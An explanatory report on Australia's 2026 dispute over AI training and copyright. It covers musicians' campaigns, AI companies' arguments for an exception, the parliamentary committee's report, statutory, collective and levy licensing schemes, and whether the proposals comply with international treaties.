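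Payment would only partly answer the competition argument. Even if it replaced a screen composer's lost income, the composer would still have lost the commissions, and many people become composers because they want to compose.

Payment of any amount would not settle the musicians' claim to a right to refuse. At Parliament House, the author Anna Funder rejected both patrons and a fund from technology companies, and said "we want our rights", according to APRA AMCOS. Payment would even more clearly fail to resolve the First Nations concern, and might make matters worse if the money went to someone with no authority to accept it.

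The campaigns' petitions don't measure how many musicians would refuse every offer, because someone who wants a higher fee and someone who would never agree can sign the same demand. The number matters because a well-funded collective scheme with firm protection for First Nations material might satisfy the signatories if most of them mainly want fair pay, but it would not if a large share want to keep their work out of AI altogether.

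### How the campaign grew

Several of the musicians were involved in the dispute well before the alliance existed. Holly Rankin and Dempsey were among the APRA AMCOS members who addressed the Senate in 2025, according to The Music. On 22 May 2026, music, screen, publishing and news organisations issued a joint statement through APRA AMCOS telling the government to "hold the line" on copyright.

The Atlantic's findings in June gave the campaign well-known names. The open letter followed on 26 June, and the visit to Parliament House on 1 July. The visitors also wanted the government to use its influence to bring AI companies into licensing talks. An early version of the letter listed more than 4,000 signatures. AdNews reported more than 7,000 on 2 July, and Asia IP reported more than 12,000 by 29 July. The signatories included authors, journalists, visual artists and businesses as well as musicians.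 The letter shows wide support across the creative industries, but it doesn't show what most musicians think, because APRA AMCOS alone has 128,000 members in Australia and New Zealand.

Overseas bodies joined the dispute in July. In a letter dated 14 July, IMPF attacked a reported plan for an "AI Training Permit" and a public benefit fund. The next day, Albanese promised artists control, although nothing shows that the letter caused the promise. The News/Media Alliance letter of 19 October, which followed the September leak, had more than 60 signatories, including the international and American record industry associations. Most represented publishers, labels or news companies, but a few were artists' groups, such as the Artists Rights Alliance and Songwriters of North America. The Digital Creators Coalition wrote separately on 2 November.

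Screen composers protested at the APRA AMCOS Screen Music Awards in Brisbane on 28 October, the night before the alliance launched. Industry leaders wore record-shaped badges with the copyright symbol. Antony Partos, who leads the Human Made campaign for the Australian Guild of Screen Composers, won the award for best music in a television drama. When accepting it, Partos asked how it was fair that composers had to fight for their future on a night meant to celebrate their work.

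The Not AI's to Take campaign launched on 18 November with 36 supporting organisations. At the ARIA Awards in Sydney that day, the audience saw a video message from Elton John supporting the Australian artists. On 17 November, before the official launch, O'Sullivan reported more than 3,200 signatures on the campaign's petition, and the count on its website had reached 13,530 by 21 November. Supporters who aren't creators or who live overseas can also sign.

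The campaign may also reach the courts. The Queenslander's *Artists eye class action over AI copyright ‘theft’* (2026) reported on 21 November that Shine Lawyers, a large Australian firm, was investigating a class action against companies including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Such a claim could be hard to win under Australian law if the companies copied the works overseas. The Point's *‘Disbelief and anger’* (2026) reported that more than 400 cartoonists and comic artists signed their own open letter within four days in early December.

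### The organisations and whom they represent

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Artists Alliance of Australia | Musicians | Advocacy, starting with copyright |
| APRA AMCOS | Songwriters, composers and music publishers | Licensing musical works and paying royalties |
| ARIA | Record companies | Trade association for the recording industry |
| Australian Independent Record Labels Association (AIR) | Australian-owned labels and independent artists | Trade association for independent recorded music |
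| Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance (MEAA) | Journalists, performers, musicians and other media workers | Trade union |

The alliance is the only organisation in the table that represents musicians alone. Creative Workplaces' *music industry support*, a government guide, describes AIR as representing both labels and independent artists. Musicians who release their own records are often both.

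MEAA is concerned with pay and working conditions. In May 2026, it was calling for regulation to deal with booking agencies that owed musicians money (Eliezer, 2026, *Predatory booking practices, budget fallout and more*). Some of the people it represents get little from copyright. A session guitarist paid by the hour may own no rights in the song or the recording, so a rule that requires the owner's permission gives the guitarist no say.

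This may help explain why the union has asked for different things. According to Global Voices (2026), MEAA asked a Senate committee in July 2024 for a power to opt out of training, a law forcing companies to pay creative workers, and public disclosure of training data. An opt-out is weaker than a requirement to get permission first. By early 2026, MEAA's Stop AI Theft campaign was objecting to the use of people's likenesses "without consent or compensation", so the union may have moved closer to the alliance's position.

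### Where artists and labels may part

Artists and labels both oppose the government's options, but they could disagree once an AI company offers a label one deal for thousands of recordings.

Music Business Worldwide reports that in the United States, the American Federation of Musicians has sued Universal and Warner, alleging that the labels licensed its members' recordings to the music generators Suno and Udio without compensating or crediting the musicians. If the allegation is right, the musicians went unpaid and uncredited even though the AI companies had the labels' permission. An Australian performer on a standard label contract could be in the same position under the law that the alliance defends.

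The alliance could address this by asking for performers' consent as well as the owner's, either in recording contracts or in the Act. Labels would probably resist, because one unwilling performer could then hold up a deal for a whole album. Sam Whiting, an academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, says in the university's *Why copyright changes could reimagine how artists are paid* that protecting copyright remains important, but that the debate is also a chance to rethink how artists are valued and paid.

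### Attitudes to AI tools

Many people in the campaign accept AI as a musical tool. Annabelle Herd, chief executive of ARIA and PPCA, said in a statement from ARIA (2025) that the two bodies were "absolutely not opposed to AI". AIR takes a similar position, according to Shouts, and the signatories to IMPF's letter wrote that the creative sectors embrace AI tools that help people make art. A producer can use software to separate a vocal from an old recording and still object to a company training a model on their songs.

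Others reject the technology more completely. The Not AI's to Take website quotes the visual artist Claire Bridge as calling AI and learning models "unethical". People who share her view can campaign alongside a label that is eager to sell licences, because a rule requiring permission first would let Bridge refuse and the label accept.

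## The AI companies' case for changing the law

AI companies say that Australian copyright law keeps them from training models in Australia, even if they are willing to pay. But they want different changes, and some Australian technology firms want no exception at all. Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on AI on 20 August 2026, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent representatives to Australia for the committee's first hearing, in Sydney on 6 October.

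### What each company wants

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, takes the firmest position. Its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said in September 2026 that the company could not build a training centre in Australia under current copyright law. Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026) quotes her calling copyright a "gating problem", which OpenAI wants resolved before it will discuss the centre's energy needs.

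Capital Brief's *OpenAI executive says it will invest in Australia* reports that eleven months earlier, another OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, had promised to work with the government on AI infrastructure whether or not the government relaxed copyright law. The two statements may be compatible, because O'Leary's condition applied only to training, and a data centre can run finished models for customers without training any.

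O'Leary did not say which new rule would satisfy OpenAI. In a 2025 submission to the British government, OpenAI favoured a broad text and data mining exception, and ITPro's *OpenAI woos UK government amid consultation on AI training and copyright* reports that it wanted no opt-out. Copyright Agency's *Response to PC interim report* (2025) quotes the reason, which was that neither side in Europe could be sure "what opt-out methods are workable and valid". Musicians make much the same complaint about opt-outs but conclude that companies should have to ask permission first.

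Anthropic has asked for less. Its submission to the committee sought targeted exemptions similar to the opt-out model the government was considering, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). Earlier in the year, Anthropic had asked for "certainty over their liability to rights holders" but not an outright exemption, Australasian Lawyer reported.

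Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a forum at Parliament House on 1 April that the company had not come to "try and convince you to change your mind" on copyright (Armstrong, 2026, *Anthropic Boss Makes Big Call on Australian Copyright Dispute*). But he had requested a meeting with the Treasurer about barriers to AI training, "particularly copyright reform", according to briefing notes described in Deccan Chronicle's *Mulling AI investment, Anthropic lobbied Australia on copyright law*. Amodei may have meant only that Anthropic would not ask for the exception the government had already rejected. Annabelle Herd of ARIA doubted this and accused Anthropic of seeking a "sweetheart deal" that overrode copyright.

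The government was also interested in a solution. Before a meeting with Amodei in February, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) wanted to know how copyright affected Anthropic's business and what alternatives the company had explored outside the Copyright Act.

Google and Microsoft argued more generally that over-regulation would make Australia unattractive to investors and reduce its productivity. Google said existing laws covered AI and that any regulation should proceed sector by sector. That reasoning would seem to favour leaving the Copyright Act unchanged, as the music bodies want, but Google has also defended training on copyright material. According to ASIG, a group of screen organisations that opposes an exception, Google told a 2024 Senate inquiry that "socially beneficial purposes" justified any breach of copyright.

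The best-known Australian advocate of reform is Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body. In July 2025 he asked for a text and data mining exception, saying that "fixing this one thing could unlock billions of dollars in foreign investment", according to an article republished by the Nelson Meers Foundation. He called for urgent reform again in June 2026.

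Other business groups disagree with him. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA, 2025) told the government that voluntary licensing was the most effective approach. The Business Council of Australia's *Submission to Attorney-General’s Department’s consultation on copyright and AI* supported voluntary deals along with a right to opt out of training. Two Australian developers, Maincode and Sovereign Australia AI, publicly committed to paying for Australian content, according to Copyright Agency's *Australian AI startups committed to paying Australians for their content* (2025). Although these commitments are not signed licences, they suggest that some developers think they can build models under the present law.

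### Learning from songs without republishing them

The developers argue that training differs from the copying that copyright law was designed to prevent. A pirate copies a record so that people can listen to it without buying it, whereas nobody listens to a training copy, which software uses to adjust a model's numbers. The model, they say, mostly learns general patterns, such as which chords tend to follow one another or how a chorus differs from a verse, and copyright has never given anyone ownership of those. If a model does reproduce a recognisable song, the owner can sue over that output, so the developers see no need for permission to train.

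Amodei has called training "highly transformative", a term from American fair use law for a use that turns a work to a new purpose.

Dean Ormston of APRA AMCOS responded that a model's value comes from "the songs, the scores, the novels, the screenplays" rather than blog posts or social media comments, according to Jenke. On this view, a developer profits from a songwriter's skill even when none of the model's output resembles the song.

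Researchers can measure how often a model reproduces its training data and how much worse it is when trained without professional work, but these measurements can't settle whether a company owes a songwriter anything when its model learns general patterns from a song.

The developers' argument is stronger for chatbots than for music generators. A chatbot trained on billions of web pages, some containing lyrics, does little to replace a record, whereas a generator trained on recordings can produce music for the same customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are best known for language models, but a new copyright exception would probably cover music generators too unless Parliament excluded them.

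### The number of owners

The companies say they could not make individual agreements with the vast number of people who own the material they want to use. A large language model is trained on billions of items, including web pages, forum posts, photo captions and song lyrics. Copyright in most of them arose automatically, so there is no register to consult. Knowing who created an item often does not identify its owner either. Chan (2026) explains in *Why are there no copyright class actions* that employers usually own what their employees create at work, and that the current owner may be several steps removed from the person who made the work.

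If a developer wanted a billion items and spent $5 per item finding and contacting the owner, the search would cost $5 billion before any owner was paid. If an average item were worth only a few cents to the developer, no price could make both sides better off, even if every owner were happy to sell. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might be willing to pay and still say it can't buy licences. Anthropic calls the owners it has trouble reaching a "long tail" of smaller rights holders.

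Farquhar made the same point at the *Australian Financial Review*'s AI summit on 2 June, when he said there was no way to train a model in Australia by making a deal with five media companies or with Australian recording artists.

Herd called this "nonsense" in a statement from ARIA (2026) the same day. She said a developer didn't need "a million signatures" because it could license about 80% of the world's sound recordings through four deals, one with each of the three major record labels and one with Merlin, which represents independent labels.

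Herd was describing recorded music, where a few companies control most of the catalogue, while Farquhar was describing everything that goes into a general model. Four deals for recordings would leave out the remaining 20% of recordings and the songs themselves, which belong to writers and publishers. ARIA also did not say whether the 80% was a share of tracks or of listening, and the two could be very different. Herd's reply is still a good answer for a company that wants to build a music generator, because the company can choose to train only on catalogues it has licensed.

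The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), which also gave evidence to the committee, called the companies' argument a fallacy. It said it handles a high volume of copyright content and contracts on a much smaller budget. But a broadcaster chooses each program and song it uses, and it needs far fewer works than training a language model requires.

The companies and the music bodies disagree about how many owners a few contracts can cover, which is a factual question. They also disagree about who should lose out when nobody can find a work's owner. The companies want to use the work anyway, perhaps paying into a common pool. If the law required permission first, they would have to leave the work out.

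APRA AMCOS told the committee that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. In September, it responded to OpenAI that there had been "not one phone call and no intention to pay". If this is right, the companies have called music licensing unworkable without approaching the main Australian society that sells it. But they may have had some contact with other owners. In March, a Treasury brief (2026) advised the Treasurer to encourage Anthropic to "continue engaging with large rights holders". In July, the ABC's managing director, Hugh Marks, said Anthropic was interested in the broadcaster's radio and audio content. Anthropic denied that it was in commercial negotiations with the ABC, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic denies ABC claim it is in talks to licence content* (2026).

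### The risk of being sued

Anthropic told the government that a proposed US$15 billion investment in Australia depended on clear copyright settings. Its concern applies even to a company that has already bought many licences, because an owner it missed could sue after it has spent months training a model at great expense. The company can't simply delete one song from the finished model, because training spreads each work's influence across the model's numbers. It might have to settle at whatever price the owner demands or train the model again, and this risk grows with the number of owners it has missed.

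Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion, or about US$3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle an American class action by authors. Chan describes this as the largest copyright class action settlement in history. The case the company settled concerned pirated copies, and the judge had found that training on lawfully acquired books did not infringe copyright, so the settlement is a poor guide to what a company would owe if it bought its training data. Nobody has ever brought a copyright class action in Australia.

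APRA AMCOS answered in November that "The certainty AI companies want is called a licence". But a licence protects a company only from the owner who granted it, and Anthropic is worried about the owners a company fails to find. APRA AMCOS's answer is therefore strong for music that a developer can license in bulk and weaker for the scattered material on the open web.

The word "certainty" also makes the law sound more doubtful than it is. Treasury told the Treasurer that developing AI in Australia with copyright material generally requires the owner's permission, so a developer that copies a song without permission can be fairly sure it is taking a legal risk. The companies want a rule that removes that risk, and whether they should have one depends on what owners would get in exchange.

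### Better models for Australians

Farquhar wanted companies to be able to train on local content. The case for this is that a model trained mainly on American material will tend to give American answers to questions about, for example, tenancy law or the school year. Training on more Australian books, journalism and music should make it more useful to Australians. This is plausible, and developers could test it by training similar models with and without the local material.

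Anthropic made a related argument about national security. It told the committee that hostile governments were using advanced AI to carry out attacks, and that Australia needed advanced models to defend itself. In Anthropic's view, this includes allowing companies to train frontier models (those among the most capable available at the time) in Australia. In the same submission, it said the industry should improve AI more slowly and asked governments to impose safety obligations.

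Neither argument clearly requires a change to copyright law. Where a company trains a model does not determine what the model learns, so a developer could license Australian songs and train on them in Texas. The Australian military could also run an overseas-trained model on computers in Australia. Training in Australia might give the government more influence over the developer, but that is a different benefit from having a model that reflects Australia.

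Herd objected to handing over Australian culture, including First Nations culture, "without permission or fair payment". The owners of local material have a good reason to charge for it if it improves a product.

### Competition from countries with looser rules

Farquhar warned at the summit that "data centres will go elsewhere, and it'll be a very sad day". The argument is that companies can already avoid an Australian copyright owner's veto by training overseas, so a strict rule only sends the construction work, jobs and tax revenue to another country. Google also told the committee that Australia could become isolated from international standards if it made its own AI rules.

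Anthropic has told the Australian government that American copyright law is settled in favour of AI training. Treasury disagreed in a brief, noting that there were 81 American lawsuits over AI and copyright as of February 2026, and that the White House considered training lawful but wanted the courts to decide.

Ormston called the data-centre argument a "distraction" and the complaint about copyright a "negotiating position". He also pointed out that more than 180 countries have copyright law, but this only partly answers Farquhar, because some of those countries have exceptions that Australia lacks. Even if a new law would bring AI training to Australia, which is a question of fact, Australians would still have to decide whether investment in data centres justifies reducing the rights of songwriters, who may get none of it.

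### The fund for creatives

In July 2026, news outlets reported that AI companies had proposed a fund for Australian creators. *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) described yearly payments resembling a subscription, alongside data-centre investments worth tens of billions of dollars. In return, the companies would get a text and data mining exemption. According to a tip-off that Senator David Pocock's office received in late June, the fund would be worth $350 million a year, about 0.5% of the $67 billion a year at which Herd valued Australia's creative and media industries.

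The letter published by IMPF on 14 July, which ARIA, PPCA and APRA AMCOS also signed, described what seems to be the same plan. It would have two parts:

- An AI Training Permit would let certain companies train in Australia on copyright works from anywhere in the world. The signatories understood that permit holders would face no copyright liability for their training.
- An Australian Public Benefit Fund would provide some compensation to Australian creatives.

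These accounts leave out who would run the fund and how it would divide the money between, for example, a songwriter and a newspaper. It is also unclear how firm the proposal was. The *Australian Financial Review* reported that Anthropic was pushing for a deal of this kind, but Anthropic declined to comment, and anonymous industry and government sources played down the prospect.

A fund would let the companies make one predictable payment instead of tracing millions of owners, and would protect them from lawsuits by owners they had missed. Creators whom no company would have contacted might also receive something. According to the IMPF letter, supporters of the plan said that it differed from the exception the government had rejected, which is true as far as payment is concerned.

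The signatories called it a text and data mining exception "by another name", because owners would still lose the right to refuse. They also said that paying only Australians would breach national treatment, a treaty rule that requires a country to give foreign copyright owners the same protection as its own. This objection is serious because a company could train in Melbourne on songs from Nashville and Lagos while only Australians were paid. If the fund paid foreign owners too, $350 million would have to cover much of the world's creative work.

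Josephine Johnston, the chief executive of Copyright Agency, objected that creators' rights would depend on the priorities of future governments and the generosity of technology companies. Michael Miller, the executive chairman of News Corp Australasia, wanted AI companies to negotiate directly with the owners of the content they use.

Amodei's remarks in April help explain why a fund might seem fair to a developer. He accepted that owners had "legitimate claims", but did not think copyright alone could address AI's economic effects. If AI made the economy grow fast enough, he said, there would be "more that we can give to everyone", and he expected governments to design new taxes to share the gains. On this view, musicians have a claim on the proceeds of AI much as other workers do. Herd, who told Anthropic to "sit down with rights holders and negotiate licences", thinks musicians own something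 the companies want and should be able to sell it. A larger fund would bring the two sides closer on money, but it would not give owners the right to negotiate that Herd was defending.

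## Schemes that would pay musicians without asking each one

On 24 November 2026 the Joint Select Committee on AI tabled its final report. The committee wants AI companies to pay Australian creators but leaves open how. Several kinds of scheme would let training go ahead without each musician's permission and collect the payments centrally. Versions already operate in Australian schools, Nordic broadcasting and European sales of phones and blank discs.

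### What the parliamentary committee recommended

The report makes more than 40 recommendations, on copyright and many other subjects, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Under Recommendation 31, the main one on copyright, the government should make it "easier and fairer" for creators and rights holders to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, as Bansal (2026) summarises it in *AI is learning from creators’ work*. Companies that don't comply would face strong penalties. Other recommendations call for transparency about training data and protection against AI-generated likenesses.

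If this summary follows the wording closely, Recommendation 31 would do little for many of the musicians in the dispute, because the music generators that compete with composers are a different kind of model. The committee may have meant AI in general, and a bill could easily use a wider term. The words "in Australia" are a more serious limit, because the rule would not cover training overseas. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee noted, in an early letter to the prime minister on 12 October, that companies train on Australian content overseas without compensating creators.

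The committee also seems to want creators to have control over their work as well as payment. Senator Jonno Duniam, its co-chair from the opposition Liberal Party, said in October that copyright holders "need to have control over how their material is used". APRA AMCOS welcomed a finding in the final report that creators must keep control of their work. A statutory licence would not give them that control. According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, the report also conditionally supports data centres and the training of frontier models in Australia. Bansal thinks these aims are in tension.

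The Coalition, the main opposition grouping, supports Labor in changing copyright law, while the music industry opposes any change, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). Labor has no majority in the Senate, so the Coalition's votes would let it pass a bill that the Greens and independents oppose. But agreeing on a bill is much harder than agreeing that artists should be paid, and the Coalition's shadow attorney-general attacked the options in the September slides.

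David Pocock, the senator who tabled those slides, wrote a 69-page dissent. According to CPA's *Pocock*, an article in the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia, he wanted the government to leave copyright law alone, enforce it and help the two sides make licensing deals. He also wanted no changes without full public consultation, modelling of the effects on copyright worldwide, and the consent of most rights holders. The consent condition would be nearly impossible to meet, because copyright has no register and nobody knows how many rights holders there are.

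A week before the report came out, the *Australian Financial Review* reported that the government was considering exempting music from any change, according to The Point. Musicians would have kept the right to be asked first, while authors and journalists would have lost it. The music industry rejected the idea, and Pocock called it a "divide and conquer strategy". An exemption might also have failed to fully protect lyrics, because they appear on so many ordinary web pages.

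### A statutory licence, on the model of schools

Australian schools copy books, articles and pictures under a statutory licence, which works roughly as follows:

1. Parliament has given the permission in the Copyright Act. A teacher who copies a chapter for a class does not contact the author, and the author can't refuse.
2. Copyright Agency, the collecting society that the government has declared for this purpose, negotiates a fee with the education authorities. If they can't agree, the Copyright Tribunal sets one.
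3. The authorities pay a yearly sum that depends on the number of students.
4. The society estimates what teachers copied, partly from surveys in a sample of schools, and divides the money accordingly.
5. Members receive their shares. The society holds money for owners who have not joined, in case they come forward.

Such licences exist because finding and negotiating with every owner can cost too much, as MinterEllison explains. The Act has similar licences for government use and for the retransmission of free-to-air television.

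A licence for AI training could follow the same steps and might measure use more accurately. A school has to reconstruct what its teachers copied, but a developer can produce an exact list of the files in its training collection. The developer would have to hand over that list, which is why the committee's transparency recommendation is so important to any payment scheme. Without lists, a collecting society would have to guess which songs were used, probably from streaming figures, and songs that few people stream would earn almost nothing even if the developer had used them.

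Money collected under the school licence has not always reached the authors it was meant for. In 2017 Fairfax Media newspapers reported that Copyright Agency had put about $15 million into a fund to campaign against changes to copyright law, including money meant for authors it had not located. The agency defended the fund as a safeguard for its members. A licence for AI training would produce more unclaimed money, because its main purpose is to cover owners who are hard to find. Parliament would need to decide in advance what happens to that money.

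A statutory licence is also easier to justify for schools than for AI companies, because a photocopied chapter helps to teach a class and rarely replaces the author's next book. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) objects that generative models are designed to produce direct substitutes for the works they were trained on, and that nobody has applied a pure right to payment to AI before. Even schools rely on voluntary licences from the music societies, rather than the statutory licence, for most of the recordings they copy.

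### Extended collective licensing in the Nordic countries

Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden introduced extended collective licensing in the early 1960s. Broadcasters wanted to play music and read out published texts without tracing every owner, and the collecting societies represented most owners but not all. The law extends a society's agreements to non-members only if the society represents a substantial share of the creators in its field. Non-members then have the same right to payment as members.

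Norway's National Library put its digitised collection of Norwegian books online this way. It signed an agreement with Kopinor, the society for authors and publishers, and pays by the number of pages it makes available. Readers in Norway can read books published up to the early 2000s, including books by authors Kopinor does not represent, and an author or publisher can have a book removed. Kopinor passes much of its income to organisations of writers and publishers, which often distribute it as grants, so a novelist may benefit without ever being paid for a particular book.

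In its original form, this system preserves a right to refuse, but the society exercises it. If the society rejects an offer, there is no agreement to extend. If Australia copied that form, APRA AMCOS could turn down an AI company on behalf of every songwriter in the country. That would give most songwriters more bargaining power than they could have alone, although a songwriter who wanted to sell could still deal directly.

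An Australian version might be weaker. MinterEllison notes that the Copyright Tribunal can already review a society's licence terms, and that a would-be licensee can apply to it if a society offers no licence or asks an unreasonable fee. The Tribunal might therefore impose a licence that the society had refused to sign. So even under a permission-first system, a songwriter who leaves AI rights with a society may not have the final say on the price.

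Australia would have to amend the Act before a society could license non-members' work. The collective option in the September slides resembles the Nordic system, but without the tradition of trust and high membership that has made that system acceptable there. News/Media Alliance (2026) called the Australian version "vague". The group's source was a 24 September post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog about what the promised licensing law will look like, written by Rita Matulionyte, a copyright scholar at Macquarie University.

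Spain has come closest to using extended licensing for AI. Its culture ministry published a draft decree in November 2024 that would have let collecting societies license works for training general-purpose AI models on behalf of non-members as well as members. Creators protested that nobody had asked them, and the ministry withdrew the draft about two months later.

### Levies, pools and Copyright Plus

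A levy pays creators without tying the payment to any particular copy. Germany began charging one on recording equipment in the 1960s, because people were taping music at home and songwriters could not find or sue them. In much of Europe, makers and importers of phones, computers and blank discs now pay a small amount on each item. The government, a tribunal or negotiation sets the amount, depending on the country. Collecting societies then divide the money among creators using data on what people listen to and copy.

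For AI, the charge could fall on training, on data centres or on the income from finished models. Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, proposed a charge on income in 2023. Companies that offer generative systems would pay collecting societies because their products can replace human work. The charge would apply wherever a model was trained, so it would address the committee's complaint about overseas training better than Recommendation 31 does. It would also be hard to evade, because companies would have to disclose their sales rather than their training data. Its weakness is that a songwriter whose work no company ever used could receive as much as one whose whole catalogue went into a model.

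Australia has tried a levy before. In 1989 Parliament made sellers of blank tapes pay a royalty into a fund for copyright owners, and in return made home taping of recordings lawful. The tape industry sued. In 1993 the High Court ruled, by four to three, that the royalty was a tax. The Constitution requires a law that imposes a tax to deal only with taxation, so the scheme in the Copyright Act was invalid. A compulsory AI levy could be invalid for the same reason, but Parliament could avoid this by putting the levy in a separate tax law.

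The fund that AI companies pitched in July 2026 was a different kind of pool, because the companies would have offered the money in exchange for protection from lawsuits. It could be quick to set up, which mattered to Anthropic because it wanted to be able to train its models lawfully in Australia before it listed on a stock exchange, So reported. For musicians, a pool based on such a deal is less secure than a levy or a statutory licence, because the law gives them no claim to a particular share.

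UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) publicised another framework on 28 October, the day before the Artists Alliance launched. Copyright Plus aims at better terms for Australian creators "without turning back the clock on AI", so it seems to assume that AI training will continue and that creators need a better return from it. The alliance could accept that, but its founders would judge the framework by whether it adds to an owner's right to refuse or replaces it.

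### The creators whom no company would approach

The best argument for a common scheme is that it could help people like the hypothetical songwriter in Hobart. Bell (2026), a lawyer in Melbourne, asked whether smaller creators would have meaningful bargaining power alongside large rights holders if the law required permission. A musician with a few hundred listeners probably would not, and a small payment from a common scheme would be better than nothing.

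Both schemes would also cover copyright owners whom an AI company has missed. A statutory licence would do this by law, and an extended licence would do it through the collecting society's agreement. Under either scheme, AI companies would pay for the licence and get most of the certainty they have asked for.

Each argument applies better to some music than to other music. The Digital Creators Coalition says no market failure justifies a statutory licence. That is persuasive for catalogues that a developer can license in bulk, but less so for amateur recordings, forgotten records and lyrics on old websites. A scheme limited to this second group would interfere much less with existing rights, but companies would also gain less from it.

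Even a generous scheme would pay some creators nothing, because collecting societies pay copyright owners. *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay* (Morrow 2026) points out that much First Nations cultural knowledge is not protected by copyright. Morrow argues that using such material is more ethically fraught as a result, because cultural protocols apply regardless of the law.

### What the objectors would lose

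Musicians object first to losing the right to refuse. Supporters of a common scheme can reply that companies already get around that right by training overseas, and that an extended licence normally lets copyright owners withdraw their work. Withdrawal does not help a songwriter who wants to keep a song out of models altogether, because training may finish before the song is withdrawn.

The loss would also affect litigation. Bansal observes that a payment scheme would let companies train if they paid, whereas the class action Shine Lawyers is investigating rests on the claim that companies should not have trained without consent. A new scheme would not have to cancel existing claims, but AI companies would probably ask Parliament to cover past training too. Musicians would want to see that part of the bill before discussing any rate.

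A second objection is that somebody else would set the price. In the school system, the Tribunal hears evidence from both sides, which protects owners from having the user set the fee. It usually looks for comparable deals between willing parties. Few of these exist yet for AI training, and there might never be many more if a statutory licence came in now. Parliament can also hold a price down, as it has done for decades by capping what commercial radio pays for recordings. A period of voluntary deals before any statutory rate would give the Tribunal better evidence, as the Productivity Commission's proposed three-year wait would have done.

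Rights holders also expect voluntary deals to end. The Digital Creators Coalition predicts that the market for licences between creators and AI developers "will cease", because a company will not pay a negotiated price for something it can get for less under the law. The coalition cites India, where the government considered a statutory licence for AI training and has not moved forward with it. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, warned that the law could displace arrangements that were "quietly working". Nasscom's interests differ from those of musicians, since it had argued for an exception under which its members would pay nothing, but its warning about the market may still be right.

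Schools' experience suggests that "cease" is too strong. Schools still buy textbooks and digital subscriptions, because a licence to copy does not supply the book. AI companies would similarly have reasons to pay a label for clean audio files, separate instrument tracks, accurate descriptions or the use of a singer's voice. But the price of the basic right to train would fall towards the statutory rate, and an owner with none of these extras to sell would have little to negotiate. Legislators could soften this by applying the statutory licence only where no voluntary one is on offer, as British law already does for some educational copying.

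### Whether the proposals would breach treaties

News/Media Alliance told the prime minister that the rumoured proposals would be "in clear violation" of several treaties. The most important is the Berne Convention of 1886, which protects authors' works across borders. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement includes most of the same duties, and the free trade agreement between Australia and the United States adds others. The argument relies mainly on two rules.

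The first is a ban on formalities. Article 5(2) of Berne provides that the enjoyment and exercise of an author's rights "shall not be subject to any formality". Countries adopted this rule in 1908 because authors had been losing their rights abroad by failing to register in each country. Both of the government's options would require owners to protect their work digitally if they want to keep it out of training. A songwriter in Nashville who had never heard of this requirement would lose control over training in Australia, which looks much like the problem the 1908 rule was meant to solve.

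The government could answer that no formality affects the copyright itself. The songwriter would still own it and could still sue a pirate, and opting out would only remove the song from an exception. Senftleben argued in 2014 that a country may attach an opt-out to an otherwise lawful exception, and that doing so can make the exception easier to defend. The European Union's exception for text and data mining relies on this reasoning. But Berne protects the exercise of rights as well as their existence, and the right to refuse training is harder to exercise if the songwriter must take a step first.

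A 2016 ruling by the European Union's highest court supports the critics. France had let a society authorise digital editions of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months. In *Soulier and Doke*, the court held that EU law did not allow this because the scheme did not ensure that each author learned of the plan, so silence could not count as consent. The ruling does not bind Australia, but it suggests that a collective scheme should try to notify individual owners. The published accounts of the slides don't mention any such notice.

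The second rule is the three-step test. Under Article 9(2) of Berne, a country may permit copying only in certain special cases, only if the copying does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and only if it does not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. In 2000, a World Trade Organization panel applied the TRIPS version of the test to an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying, and decided that the exemption for these businesses failed. The panel held that a special case must be clearly defined and narrow, and that an exception conflicts with normal exploitation if it competes with the ways owners ordinarily earn money from the right.

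The quota option would probably fail as well. It would cover works of every kind, and any company that had made enough deals could use it. It would compete directly with the training licences that owners have begun to sell. Owners outside the deals would get nothing, which makes the prejudice to them hard to call reasonable. The best defence is that training does not use a song as music, so licensing songs for training is not part of their normal exploitation. This defence gets weaker with each new training licence that a label sells. Japan's broad exception of 2018 rests on a similar idea, and no country has challenged it at the World Trade Organization.

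The collective option has a better chance of passing the test because it includes payment. When countries agreed on Article 9(2) in 1967, the conference report gave the example of photocopying in industrial firms, where fair payment could keep the prejudice to authors from being unreasonable. But payment helps only with the third step. The scheme would still have to be a special case and not conflict with normal exploitation of the music, and a licence covering all music for all commercial training would be hard to fit within either condition. Defenders of extended licensing reply that the test does not apply because such licensing is a way of managing rights, not an exception. This argument is convincing where a representative society has freely agreed to the deal, but much less convincing if a tribunal could impose one.

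Other scholars see payment as the way to reconcile the two sides. In 2024, Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia argued for allowing machine learning on protected works while giving authors a statutory right to be paid. Neither they nor Senftleben would call every scheme that bypasses individual permission a breach.

The rights holders' other treaty claims vary in strength. A fund that paid only Australians would very probably breach the requirement of national treatment. The Digital Creators Coalition says the agreement with the United States also requires national treatment. The claim about an owner's right to transfer copyright freely is weaker, since an owner could still sell a song after an AI company had trained on it. The term "clear violation" therefore fits some versions of the proposals but is too strong for others.

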